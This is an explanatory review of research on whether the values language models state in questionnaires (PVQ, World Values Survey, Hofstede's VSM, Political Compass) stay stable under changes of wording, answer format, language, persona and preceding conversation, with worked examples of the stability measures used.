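# Are the values that language models state stable across wording, language, persona and context?

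## What it means for a stated value to be stable, and how stability is measured

For several years, researchers have given large language models questionnaires that psychologists and pollsters wrote for people, and have reported the answers as the model's values. These studies measure stated values, meaning the values a model expresses when asked about them. Its behavior in a task may suggest different ones. Calling the answers "the model's values" also assumes that they would stay the same if the questions were reworded, translated or asked after an unrelated conversation.

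Changing a single word in a prompt can change the value a model states. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the proposition "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The model agreed when asked for its "thoughts" on the proposition but disagreed when asked for its "view". Two researchers who each used only one of these words would have reached opposite conclusions about the model's sexual morals.

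Value stability is the degree to which a model's stated values stay the same when something that should not matter to them changes. People rely on models' stated values to judge whether a chatbot with millions of users will push those users politically. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) adds safety assessment and the use of models as stand-ins for human research participants, both of which depend on a model having stable dispositions. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's values to the setting of the test. How far claims can extend beyond that setting depends on how stable the values are.

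### The questionnaires

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which consists of 40 short portraits of people. Respondents rate how much they resemble each one on a six-point scale. "It is important to her to have a good time" counts towards hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" counts towards conformity. The ratings yield scores for ten basic values, which also include benevolence, power, tradition and security. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) explains that the items deliberately leave out context because his theory treats basic values as holding across situations. The questionnaire is therefore built on the assumption that any respondent's values are stable.

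The World Values Survey (WVS) polls adults in more than 100 societies on social, political, economic and religious questions. Researchers often compare a model's answers with those of national populations. The organisers are strict about wording even with human respondents. The World Values Survey (2014) documentation requires every country in a wave to use the common questionnaire "fully and faithfully" and to omit no more than 12 questions.

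Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module (VSM) uses 24 questions to score six dimensions of national culture, such as individualism versus collectivism. One set of items in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) asks respondents to imagine an ideal job and rate the importance of its features on a Likert scale, a set of ordered answers that here runs from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), Hofstede insists that the module is only for comparing matched groups, such as people in the same occupations at the same company in different countries. New groups usually reproduce the differences between his country scores, but they cannot be expected to reproduce the scores themselves. No country has a matched group for a language model, so the claim that a model scores like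 a particular nation on the VSM is weak even if the model's answers are stable.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) distinguishes between interpreting answers with a scoring key and comparing them with data from human populations. Unstable answers undermine both methods. If an answer changes, the model is scored as holding a different value under a key, and a comparison can match it to a different country.

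### What can vary, and what should make a difference

The first source of variation is chance. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics* that a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). It can always choose the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can draw at random from those probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how varied the draws are. Random draws can produce different answers to the same prompt.

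Everything else a researcher can vary is in the prompt. The researcher can shuffle the answer options; *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) ran each questionnaire under 50 random orders. The question can also be paraphrased. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) reworded "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" as "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" Researchers can change the answer format, asking for an option's number instead of its wording, or for free text instead of a choice. They can translate the question, or have the model hold a conversation about something else first. Finally, they can assign a persona, which is a character or role that the prompt tells the model to play. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues,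 2024) took some of its personas from Tolkien, so some prompts began by telling the model that it was Gandalf.

If a stated value is stable, the answer should stay the same when the question is paraphrased, the options are reordered, or the reply is given as "2" instead of "rather important", because none of these changes what is being asked. Moore and colleagues assume that consistency is a necessary condition for having a value. They expect less consistency across different questions on the same topic, since a person may oppose euthanasia morally without wanting it to be illegal.

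A model told to play a villain should change its answers and stop putting benevolence first. A model that has just discussed chess has not been told to change, so it should answer as it did before. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) therefore tests stability and steerability separately. Stability means that a result belongs to the model and persists when the form of the evaluation changes but its meaning does not. Steerability is how reliably a prompt makes a model express the values specified, and a stable model may still be hard to steer.

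The villain and the chess game are easy cases, but others are harder. Kovač and colleagues (2024) point out that an assistant open to misuse might do better to keep its values even under a persona instruction, whereas a simulation of a diverse population needs them to change. A preceding conversation is a good test of stability only if, like the chess game, it has nothing to do with values. Schwartz allows that people's priorities at work or in the family may vary around their general ones, and a long talk about caring for a dying parent could reasonably affect a later answer about benevolence.

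Moore and colleagues expect someone fluent in two languages to answer a question similarly in both, with some noise because translations are imperfect. Translation quality varies between questionnaires. Schwartz has each PVQ translation translated back into English by someone who has not seen the original, typically for three rounds. Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* page publishes translations that other researchers send in, "without quality control". If a model scores differently in Turkish, the cause may therefore be the Turkish text. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) recommends treating language as a separate experimental condition, without assuming that two translations measure the same thing.

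People do not answer with perfect consistency either. Survey researchers have long known that "forbid" and "not allow" can draw different responses even though they mean the same thing. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared models with people on this and other wording effects, and found that every model it tested also shifted after changes that do not affect human respondents. Since people vary too, the standard for a model should be somewhat below perfect agreement, though Röttger and colleagues consider the instability they saw far more extreme than anything known from people.

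### Separating noise from the effect of the prompt

Two wordings that bring two answers do not yet prove that the wording mattered. The model might have given both answers to either wording. The law of total variance separates the two possibilities, variance being the average squared distance of the answers from their mean:

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance of the prompt averages

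Suppose a model answers 2 or 4 equally often under wording A and always answers 5 under wording B. Under A, the mean is 3 and each answer is one point from it, so the variance is 1. Under B, the variance is 0. If both wordings are used equally often, the average variance within a wording is 0.5. The means for the two wordings are 3 and 5, each one point from the overall mean of 4, so the variance between wordings is 1.0. The total variance is 1.5, of which 0.5 is noise and 1.0 is due to wording.

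Asking wording A a thousand times would measure its average of 3 precisely but provide no information about wording B. Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling noise but not the effect of wording. Röttger and colleagues used a temperature of zero, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap between "thoughts" and "view".

The split between noise and wording effect also depends on which prompts a study uses and how often. If nine queries in ten used wording A, the noise would rise to 0.9 and the wording effect would fall to 0.36, even though the model had not changed. For the same reason, a study that tries only a few near-identical phrasings will find little prompt effect. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) guard against this by sampling 300 prompt configurations for each setup, varying language, framing, instructions, answer format,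 option order and persona wording, among other things. They calculate the noise term directly from the probabilities a model assigns to the four answers of a political questionnaire. They then divide the prompt term among the factors they varied, leaving a remainder that no single factor explains.

Many researchers average over prompts. *The Generation Gap* (2024) put 249 WVS questions to models, found that answers to 56.3% of them were inconsistent across eight prompts, and used the average score. This was partly justified because on 95.5% of the questions more than half of the responses fell on one option or its neighbours. But averages can mislead, as in the example above, where the average is 4 even though wording B never produces that answer.

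### Keeping the order of values, and the order of personas

Variance describes one score at a time, but a PVQ profile contains ten, one for each value. Schwartz notes that the values' relative priority is usually what matters, because acting on one value tends to hinder another. Psychologists therefore check whether a person's values keep the same order between two points in time, and Kovač and colleagues make the same comparison for language models between two conversations.

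Ipsative stability is how consistently one person, persona or model orders its own values from one context to another. For example, four values might rank 1, 2, 3, 4 after a chat about grammar and 2, 1, 3, 4 after a chat about jokes. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between the two orders. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the change in each value's rank and n is the number of values. Here two values each moved one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and a full reversal gives −1. The same swap between neighbours in a list of ten values would give 0.99, so a correlation is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the list.

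Rank-order stability is whether several people or personas keep the same order on one value. If the nurse scores above the judge on benevolence after one conversation, does she still do so after the next? The two measures can disagree completely, as in this invented case:

| Persona | After a chat about grammar | After a chat about jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | benevolence 6, security 4, power 2 | benevolence 5, security 4, power 2 |
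| Judge | benevolence 5, security 4, power 3 | benevolence 6, security 4, power 3 |

Each persona still ranks benevolence first and keeps its other values in the same order, so ipsative stability is perfect. But the two personas have swapped places on benevolence, so the correlation between their old and new ranks on that value is −1. Conversely, if every persona's benevolence score fell by four points, the personas would keep their order on benevolence, but it would drop to the bottom of each profile. If every score fell by one point for every persona, both measures would show perfect stability, which is why Kovač and colleagues (2023) also track changes in the average level.

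The 2024 procedure uses five conversation topics, calculates the correlation for each pair of topics and averages the results. For rank-order stability, it also averages over the ten values. Each questionnaire item is given separately after the conversation, so earlier answers cannot influence later ones. A model with no assigned persona has only an ipsative score, because there is nobody to rank it against. The choice of measure matters for real models, since in this study one model's characters kept orderly profiles while drifting towards the same one.

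### Repeatable answers that measure something else

Psychologists distinguish lasting traits from temporary states. A questionnaire score can represent a trait only if it stays consistent across repeated tests and different contexts, which Ye and colleagues call reliability. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) makes stability part of the definition of a model's values, describing them as a latent and stable structure of preferences across diverse contexts. A questionnaire must also be valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure.

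A model's answers can be repeatable without containing any information about its values. If a model always picks the last option and the options always appear in the same order, it will give the same answers under any paraphrase and after any conversation. *QSTN* (2025) reports that all nine models in an earlier test favoured the last answer offered. Shuffling the options exposes this bias, but averaging the answers across shuffles can hide it again. Debevc and colleagues show that a model that always picks the first option then lands in the exact centre of their political map, so it looks moderate.

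Meyer and colleagues use a subtler check, based on the way personality questionnaires often pair an item such as "I worry about things" with a reversed one such as "I keep my cool". On a five-point scale, an anxious respondent might answer 5 and 1. If a model answers 4 to both, its answers don't indicate whether it is anxious. Half the difference between them is 0, which puts the trait at the midpoint of the scale, and their average is 4, which is one point above the midpoint because of response bias. Across 56 models, this bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% among people. Five of the models gave the same number to every item. The models looked highly reliable on questionnaires with few or no reversed items, but that reliability disappeared on balanced ones.

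Those tests covered personality and attitudes to risk, so they do not show how much of a published value profile comes from the same bias. The PVQ is still vulnerable to it, because its portraits describe people who consider the value in question important, so a habit of agreeing raises every score. Comparing the order of the ten values partly protects against this, since a bias that raises all ten scores equally does not change their order. But if a model always picks the last option and the options are in a fixed order, all ten values tie, leaving no order to compare.

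## Experiments that change the wording or format of the question

The reversed answer on sex outside marriage came from a larger experiment in which Röttger and colleagues gave language models the Political Compass Test. This online questionnaire has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers, none neutral, and places respondents on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). Twelve earlier studies had used it on language models. Ten of them pressed the model to pick one of the four answers, and none of the twelve had shown that its results would hold under a different prompt.

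Without that pressure, the models often did not pick an option. Four of the ten models gave no valid answer to any proposition, and the most compliant, a small Mistral model, gave none to about a quarter of them. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, the models stressed that they could not express an opinion in 95 and argued both sides in 63. Adding "You have to pick one of the four options" got GPT-3.5 to answer validly most of the time but hardly changed GPT-4's behavior.

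For the paraphrase test, the researchers used the two models that complied most, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, and introduced each proposition in ten near-identical ways. Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the map but moved a long way within it. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition, its economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. This shift is larger than the distance between the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

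Answers changed again when the models responded in free text. When asked to take a clear stance in a blog post or a similar format, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in multiple choice, and Mistral did the same with 23. No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement. This one-way shift suggests a tendency to agree when answer options are shown, more than random variation.

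### Rewording, related questions and open answers

Moore and colleagues tested this finding on larger models and far more questions, and the result went against their expectations. They used GPT-4 to write questions on controversial and uncontroversial topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. The set has about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, including paraphrases and translations, or 3,793 questions on 180 topics without the translations. Two of the researchers read all the English paraphrases and removed only three for changing the meaning. Annotators who checked the other languages judged that all the paraphrases had the same meaning in only 69% of the sets.

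The study compared a model's answers across paraphrases of one question, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice answers and open-ended arguments, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. It also had 165 people in the United States answer the controversial American questions in English. Of these, 81 saw paraphrases and 84 saw related questions, so there is no human comparison for open-ended arguments or translation.

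To score consistency, the researchers took the probabilities that a model gave to "supports" and "opposes" for each version of a question. They then found the centroid, which is the distribution closest on average to all the versions, and calculated how far the versions lay from it. The distance comes from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q through their midpoint M:

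JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) is the average, under P, of the log of the ratio of P's probabilities to M's. Suppose a model is certain to support euthanasia under one wording and certain to oppose it under another. The centroid is then 50–50, and each version's divergence from it is ¾ ln(4/3), or about .22. The paper gives a maximum of about .46 for such a complete flip, which is the square root of .22, but the printed formula omits the square root.

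On this scale, the mean inconsistency across related questions was .29 for people. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it was .12 for the base model, which Meta had trained only to continue text, and .19 for the fine-tuned model, which was trained further to follow instructions and converse. The fine-tuned model's inconsistency also varied much more by topic, from 0 to .45 (almost a complete flip), while the base model's stayed between .07 and .20. For example, the fine-tuned model scored about .4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

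People look less consistent than the models here partly because of how the study recorded their answers. A model that shifts from 55–45 for yes to 55–45 for no is counted as barely changing, but a person who can only answer yes or no is counted as reversing completely. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this, and the gap shrinks when they use a measure that treats people and models alike.

The questions themselves may also explain some of the difference between topics. Two of the five euthanasia questions ask whether legalisation could lead to misuse or to involuntary killing. Someone can fear misuse and still want euthanasia to be legal, but the scoring treats those answers as opposing. On women's rights, "yes" is the supportive answer to all four questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would score perfectly. The models did lean towards "yes", but overall consistency barely changed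 when the researchers kept only questions on which "yes" means support, so this tendency does not account for most of the pattern.

Llama 3 and GPT-4o both answered related questions more consistently on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent on the uncontroversial topics, while for GPT-4o the difference was only about 17%. Base models were generally more consistent than their fine-tuned versions. Llama 3 may be an exception on paraphrases, but the paper's text and a figure caption conflict on which version was more consistent.

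Most models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended arguments than in multiple choice. The drop was 27% for the Chinese model Yi and 57% for a Japanese model from Stability AI. Answers stayed fairly consistent across translations, although every model, including Yi, was most consistent in English on American topics.

Moore and colleagues conclude that large models are more consistent than not, but they limit this to models with at least 34 billion parameters, which excludes the 7-billion-parameter Mistral in the earlier paraphrase test. The two teams also measured consistency differently. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as contradictory if any of ten wordings reversed the answer. If exactly one wording had done so on each of the 23 propositions they counted as contradictory for GPT-3.5, 96% of all its answers would still have matched the majority answer. Moore's measure of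 inconsistency is close to zero when nine versions in ten agree, so such rare reversals barely affect it.

### Changing how the answers are presented

Khan and colleagues changed the answer format but kept the wording of the questions. They gave 180 questions, each with a four-point scale, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. The questions came from a collection based on the WVS and Pew Research Center polls. In one test, they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important". In the other, they asked for the option's full text instead of its number.

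Both changes shifted the answers of all five models. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the standard deviation between 15 countries, which was 0.114. The average shift was often larger than that.

Another experiment looked for values in the models' decisions. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in pairs with opposing cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated them. The researchers varied whether the model compared two letters or rated each alone; whether the scale had four, five or six points; whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant; and whether the model had to give reasons first. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, 0.770, on letters that differed in long-term versus short-term orientation, but an effect of only 0.015 on letters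 that differed in attitudes to hierarchy. These figures can't be judged against the 0.114 yardstick, which describes survey answers.

Some of these changes probably alter the task itself. Comparing two letters is different from rating one, and a model that writes out its reasons can draw on them when it picks a number. A job applicant might also value different things in a cover letter than a hiring manager would, although Khan and colleagues argue that the three roles should not lead to different views of its quality. They also cite evidence that people judge options differently when they evaluate them together rather than separately, and that having to justify a choice can change it. No people did the cover-letter task, so its results cannot show that models are less stable than people. Reversing a scale or asking for "Rather important" instead of "2" is a much cleaner test of stability.

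Other researchers have since confirmed that the presentation of the answers matters. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine models on 62 WVS questions with ten kinds of change to the prompts, repeating each prompt 25 times for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. All nine models were biased towards the last option, and Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was listed last as when it was listed first. Paraphrasing usually reduced the stability of the answers more than swapping in synonyms did, and paraphrasing combined with a reversed scale reduced it most for nearly every model. Longer scales also made most models less stable.

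Larger models were more consistent. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often kept exactly the same distribution of answers on more than half the questions, while the smallest Llama did so on fewer than 5%. This is a very strict standard because the models ran at their default temperature, so sampling noise alone could make two sets of 25 answers differ. The smaller models also varied more from one repeat to the next.

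*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of reading a model's answer: the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the whole written answer, and the text the model generates. Results from all three varied considerably with the style of the prompt and the labels and order of the options.

Factual questions provide a useful control, since some instability may have nothing to do with values. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, made the same changes to three sets of factual questions and three sets of value or opinion questions, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature zero. They defined consistency as the share of prompt variants that produced a model's most common answer to a question. It averaged .849 on factual questions and .787 on opinion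 questions, but the type of change mattered more than the type of question:

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | .485 | .328 |
| Layout and spacing | .873 | .743 |
| Option labels | .827 | .771 |
| Paraphrase | .938 | .888 |
| Spelling mistakes | .938 | .917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | .943 | .928 |
| Near-synonyms | .938 | .933 |

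The figures for option order may overstate how often reordering changes a model's answer. Kamal and colleagues describe converting replacement labels back to the original letters, but they describe no such step for reordered options. If they compared letters, a model that chose "agree" both times would count as having changed its answer when "agree" moved from A to D. The low score on factual questions adds to this doubt, because a model that can answer a question correctly should do so wherever the right option appears. The other rows are not affected, and they still show that opinion answers change less under a paraphrase than under a new layout or new labels.

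### Forced choices and the neutral option

Some researchers see a stable system of values in the same kind of forced answer that Röttger and colleagues distrust. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and told them to reply only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has a utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is

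P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If this formula fits the choices well, they follow a consistent underlying order. The fit improved with scale, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. Like averaging over shuffled options, pooling the two orders can hide position bias, because a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent.

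Mazeika and colleagues also inferred from such choices that GPT-4o values lives differently by country, placing American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues suspected that the question format produced this ranking. They asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, for every pair of 11 countries in both orders. When GPT-4o had to state a preference on a four-point scale, its answers ranked the countries. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in 100% of comparisons, which left no ranking.

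One reading is that the format created the ranking. GPT-4o treats the lives as equal, but when the prompt forbids this answer, it chooses by some trivial association with a country's name, which then looks like a value. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that if a model picks a side only when forced to, we learn little about the model from its choice. The other reading is that GPT-4o has a weak preference but answers "No preference" because that is the acceptable answer. A perfectly indifferent model should have split its forced choices evenly, and GPT-4o did not. Offering a neutral option can also bias the answers. Rupprecht and colleagues found that larger models drifted towards the centre of a scale whenever it had a middle option.

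The experiment doesn't show which of these readings is right. The forced choices show that something in GPT-4o pushes its answers in a consistent direction. To call it a value, we would need evidence that it also affects what the model does when it can stay neutral, and on this question GPT-4o stayed neutral every time it had that option. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings about single lives, whereas the original study derived exchange rates from fitted utility curves, so they reproduced a ranking but not the size of the differences within it.

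A real preference should also respond sensibly when the options get better or worse. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika's set and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, changing one property by degrees. After checks with another model, 100 of these seven-version series remained. Models then had to choose between each version and each of the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

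Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences never went backwards, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models compared two rungs directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they were not confused about the ladders. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, including the smallest, which went from 25.3% to 58.2%, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5. Larger models did not consistently score higher, as the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model beat the largest both with and without reasoning.

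This weakens the claim that coherence comes with scale, but the test is both strict and lenient. A sequence fails if a single rung does even slightly worse than the one below, though smooth rising curves still fitted the results well on average (R² of .932). A sequence that never rises also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the top score, 80.1%, but its curves were notably flat and only 58% of its sequences showed a reliable upward trend. Forced choices therefore show a good deal of order, but not enough to support fine comparisons between outcomes.

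### Why Moore and Khan reached different conclusions

Moore and colleagues found consistency and Khan and colleagues did not. A difference between models cannot fully explain this, because both studies tested GPT-4o. The two teams agree that prompts steer models poorly towards chosen values, but they measured different things when they tested stability.

Moore's questions have two sides, and a model is consistent if it stays on one of them, whereas Khan's have four points and any movement counts as a change. A model might say that religion, family and everything else on a survey is "very important", and then, after a change of format, say "rather important" on 40% of the questions. A measure of support and opposition would record no reversal. On Khan's scale, each step is a third of a point, so the average shift would be 0.13, which is larger than the difference between countries.

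The studies also differed in what they changed. Moore and colleagues mostly altered the question, and Kamal's results suggest that this has a fairly small effect on models' responses. Khan and colleagues altered the answer options, which has a larger effect. Moore's team also shuffled the answer options and found an order bias only in smaller models. But those questions had two options, and Rupprecht and colleagues found that responses become less stable as the scale gets longer.

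Finally, the two teams used different baselines to judge whether a change was large. Moore and colleagues compared the variation in models' answers with the variation in one person's answers to several versions of a question. Khan and colleagues compared it with the differences between national averages, which are small because averaging cancels out most of the disagreement among individuals. A model's answers can easily vary less than a person's and still shift by more than the gap between two countries. Neither comparison shows how much a national average would change if pollsters reversed the scale.

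If a large model favours legal euthanasia under several paraphrases, it will probably favour it under the next one, at least in multiple choice. The claim that its answers are closer to Germany's than to Turkey's is less reliable, because it depends on differences of about a third of a step on a four-point scale, and reversing the order of the options can move the answers by more than that.

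## Experiments with unrelated conversations and assigned personas

In the tests of wording and format, the value question usually came with nothing before it. Chatbot users often ask such questions partway through a conversation, after the chatbot has corrected a sentence or written a poem. Kovač and colleagues (2023) tested whether earlier text unrelated to values changes the answers.

They mainly tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. In the first experiment, they had GPT-4 play a human user and gave it an opening message about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke. The two models exchanged five more messages, then the simulated user asked one question from the PVQ. In a second experiment, the question took the form of a chat message, a configuration file, Python code, C++ code or a LaTeX document. In a third, it followed the first paragraph of the Wikipedia article on one of six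 music genres, from gospel to heavy metal. GPT-3.5 answered each question separately, always with its most probable option. The researchers ran the whole questionnaire 50 times in each context, with a different random order of answer options each time.

For each of the ten values, they then compared the differences between contexts with the spread across the 50 orders. Conversation topic and text format shifted all ten values significantly, and the music paragraphs shifted all except power. Similarly, on Hofstede's VSM, topic and format shifted all six cultural dimensions, and the music paragraphs shifted four.

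A significant result here means that option order alone is unlikely to explain the shift, but the shift may still be small, because 50 runs per context are enough to detect small ones. Kovač and colleagues measured the size of the shifts with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. The largest d was 5.86, for power, which scored higher in C++ than in a chat. In the human studies they examined, the largest d was 0.53, both for the change in conformity between the ages of 20 and 28 and for the change in benevolence after young adults read a text meant to increase it.

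Those two figures are calculated with different kinds of standard deviation. For people, it is the spread among individuals, while for GPT-3.5 it is the spread of one model's scores when the options are reordered. If a value moves by half a point in both cases, d is 0.5 for people whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, but 5 for a model whose scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Kovač and colleagues treat each option order as if it were a participant, and they concede that the analogy is "not perfect".

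Their ipsative correlations, which compare a model's whole value profile in two contexts, are easier to interpret because they don't divide by that spread:

| Contexts compared | Correlation between value profiles |
|---|---|
| Two conversations, neither about a joke | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| The joke conversation and any other | 0.40 to 0.52 |
| Two music paragraphs | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| Two formats, neither in Python or C++ | 0.68 to 0.86 |
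| Python or C++ and any other format | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| The same people at 20 and at 28 | 0.59 |

The music paragraphs changed nine values significantly but left the profile mostly intact. The lowest correlation for the music paragraphs was 0.77, slightly above the 0.75 for Swedish soldiers before and after six months in Afghanistan. Most of the instability between conversations came from one topic, the joke, and most of the instability between formats came from program code.

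The near-zero correlations for C++ may mean that the format made GPT-3.5 worse at filling in a questionnaire, rather than that it changed the values the model expressed. C++ lowered the scores for benevolence, universalism and self-direction and raised those for power and achievement. If GPT-3.5 normally rates the first three high and the other two low, giving much the same answer to every item would produce the same pattern.

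### An individual or a superposition of perspectives

Kovač and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop treating a language model as an individual who has values. They call the model a "superposition of perspectives", a term from quantum mechanics, where a particle is in a superposition of states until a measurement leaves it in one. A model learns from text by many people with different values, and every prompt brings out a perspective from which the model continues. On this account, no prompt is neutral, and a questionnaire measures the perspective its own prompt brings out. A perspective is broader than a character, since it can belong to a log file that no person wrote or to code that thousands of people wrote.

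The joke and code results fit this account well. The music results fit it less well, because six different contexts produced nearly the same profile. Unless the account predicts which contexts will change the perspective, it is compatible with any result, including a model that almost always answers like one individual. A defender could explain the music results, for example, by supposing that all six paragraphs happened to evoke the same perspective.

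Results from one version of GPT-3.5 also can't show how language models in general behave. Kovač and colleagues repeated the format experiment on five other models. The average ipsative correlations for all six ranged from 0.13 to 0.49, which suggests that sensitivity to format was common in 2023. Which model looked most stable depended on the measure. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had the best rank-order stability of the six but the second-worst ipsative stability.

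### Personas that drift together

Kovač and colleagues (2024) extended the conversation test to 21 models from six families: Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5. They told each model to play one of 60 Tolkien characters or one of 50 real people, including Marilyn Monroe and Stalin. A second copy of the model played the user, and the two exchanged three messages on one of the same five topics before the PVQ.

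Rank-order stability measures how well the characters kept their order on each value. The best model, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, scored 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. The two GPT-3.5 versions scored only 0.15 and 0.20 for the fictional characters. In humans, it was 0.57 for children followed from age 10 to 12, and 0.66 for adults followed for eight years from age 20.

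The comparison with people is indirect, because the participants in these human studies didn't answer questionnaires right after conversations about unrelated topics such as chess. Kovač and colleagues argue that it favors the models, because years of growing up should change values more than a change of topic does, and because Gandalf's character is more settled than a ten-year-old's. A model that scores below people has therefore done worse on an easier test, and scoring above them would not show that its values are as stable as theirs.

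With no persona assigned, some models scored above the two human groups. Ipsative stability was 0.84 for Mixtral and 0.73 for the largest Qwen model, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for the human groups. The Llama 2 base model with 70 billion parameters scored only 0.17. So by early 2024 some models kept a stable value profile across unrelated conversations and others did not, and neither "individual" nor "superposition" describes them all.

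Every fine-tuned model in this comparison had higher ipsative stability than its base version, whereas Moore and colleagues generally found base models more consistent. The results may differ because the two studies used different measures. Moore's measure barely changes when nearly equal probabilities shift slightly, but the PVQ test counts only the most probable option, so the same shift can rearrange the whole profile.

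Longer conversations made Mixtral's personas less stable. Rank-order stability for the fictional characters fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43, with most of the fall complete by message 35. Ipsative stability hardly changed. This could happen if all the characters moved towards the same profile, each keeping an orderly set of values but one increasingly like the others'. For example, if Gandalf scored 5.5 on benevolence and Sauron 1.5, a shift of half a point after a chat about jokes could not change their order, but it easily could if their scores had drifted to 4.6 and 4.4.

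To check this explanation, Kovač and colleagues obtained a neutral profile by giving Mixtral the PVQ with no persona and no conversation. The characters' profiles became more like this neutral profile as the conversations got longer. The researchers describe the model as gradually "ignoring" the persona instruction, and they suspect that fine-tuning for use as an assistant causes this. They ran this experiment only on Mixtral, the most stable model, because testing one model on one population takes about 300,000 queries.

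A donation task also tested whether the characters' actions matched their stated values. Each Tolkien character had ten silver coins and met a series of poor, hungry elves, dwarves, orcs, humans and hobbits. For the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave less. But the correlation between benevolence and giving was below 0.3 even for Mixtral.

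That figure partly reflects noise in both measures. Mixtral's donations were also unstable across topics, with a rank-order stability of 0.31. If the noise in the two measures is unrelated, the highest correlation they could show is roughly the square root of 0.43 × 0.31, or 0.37. A weak observed correlation is therefore compatible with a fairly strong underlying link. Even so, a single questionnaire can predict a character's conduct only as well as the weak observed correlation allows.

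Every model in both studies is now several generations old, so these scores are of historical interest. The method is still more useful than the scores.

### Steering a model on purpose

Kovač and colleagues (2023) also measured steerability, using a controllability score calculated after putting all the value scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

controllability = mean score of the targeted values − mean score of the other values

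If the prompt describes a person who cares greatly about power and achievement, and the model's answers then put both values at 0.9 and the other eight at an average of 0.3, its score is the difference, 0.6. The researchers averaged this score over four groups of target values, so a model that ignored the instruction would score about zero. Of 16 models, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which had changed its profile after a joke, was also the easiest to steer deliberately on the PVQ, scoring 0.68 to GPT-4's 0.52. On the VSM, no model scored above 0.28. Exaggeration raises the score, because a model that portrays someone who cares only about power scores higher than one that portrays a realistic person who puts power first.

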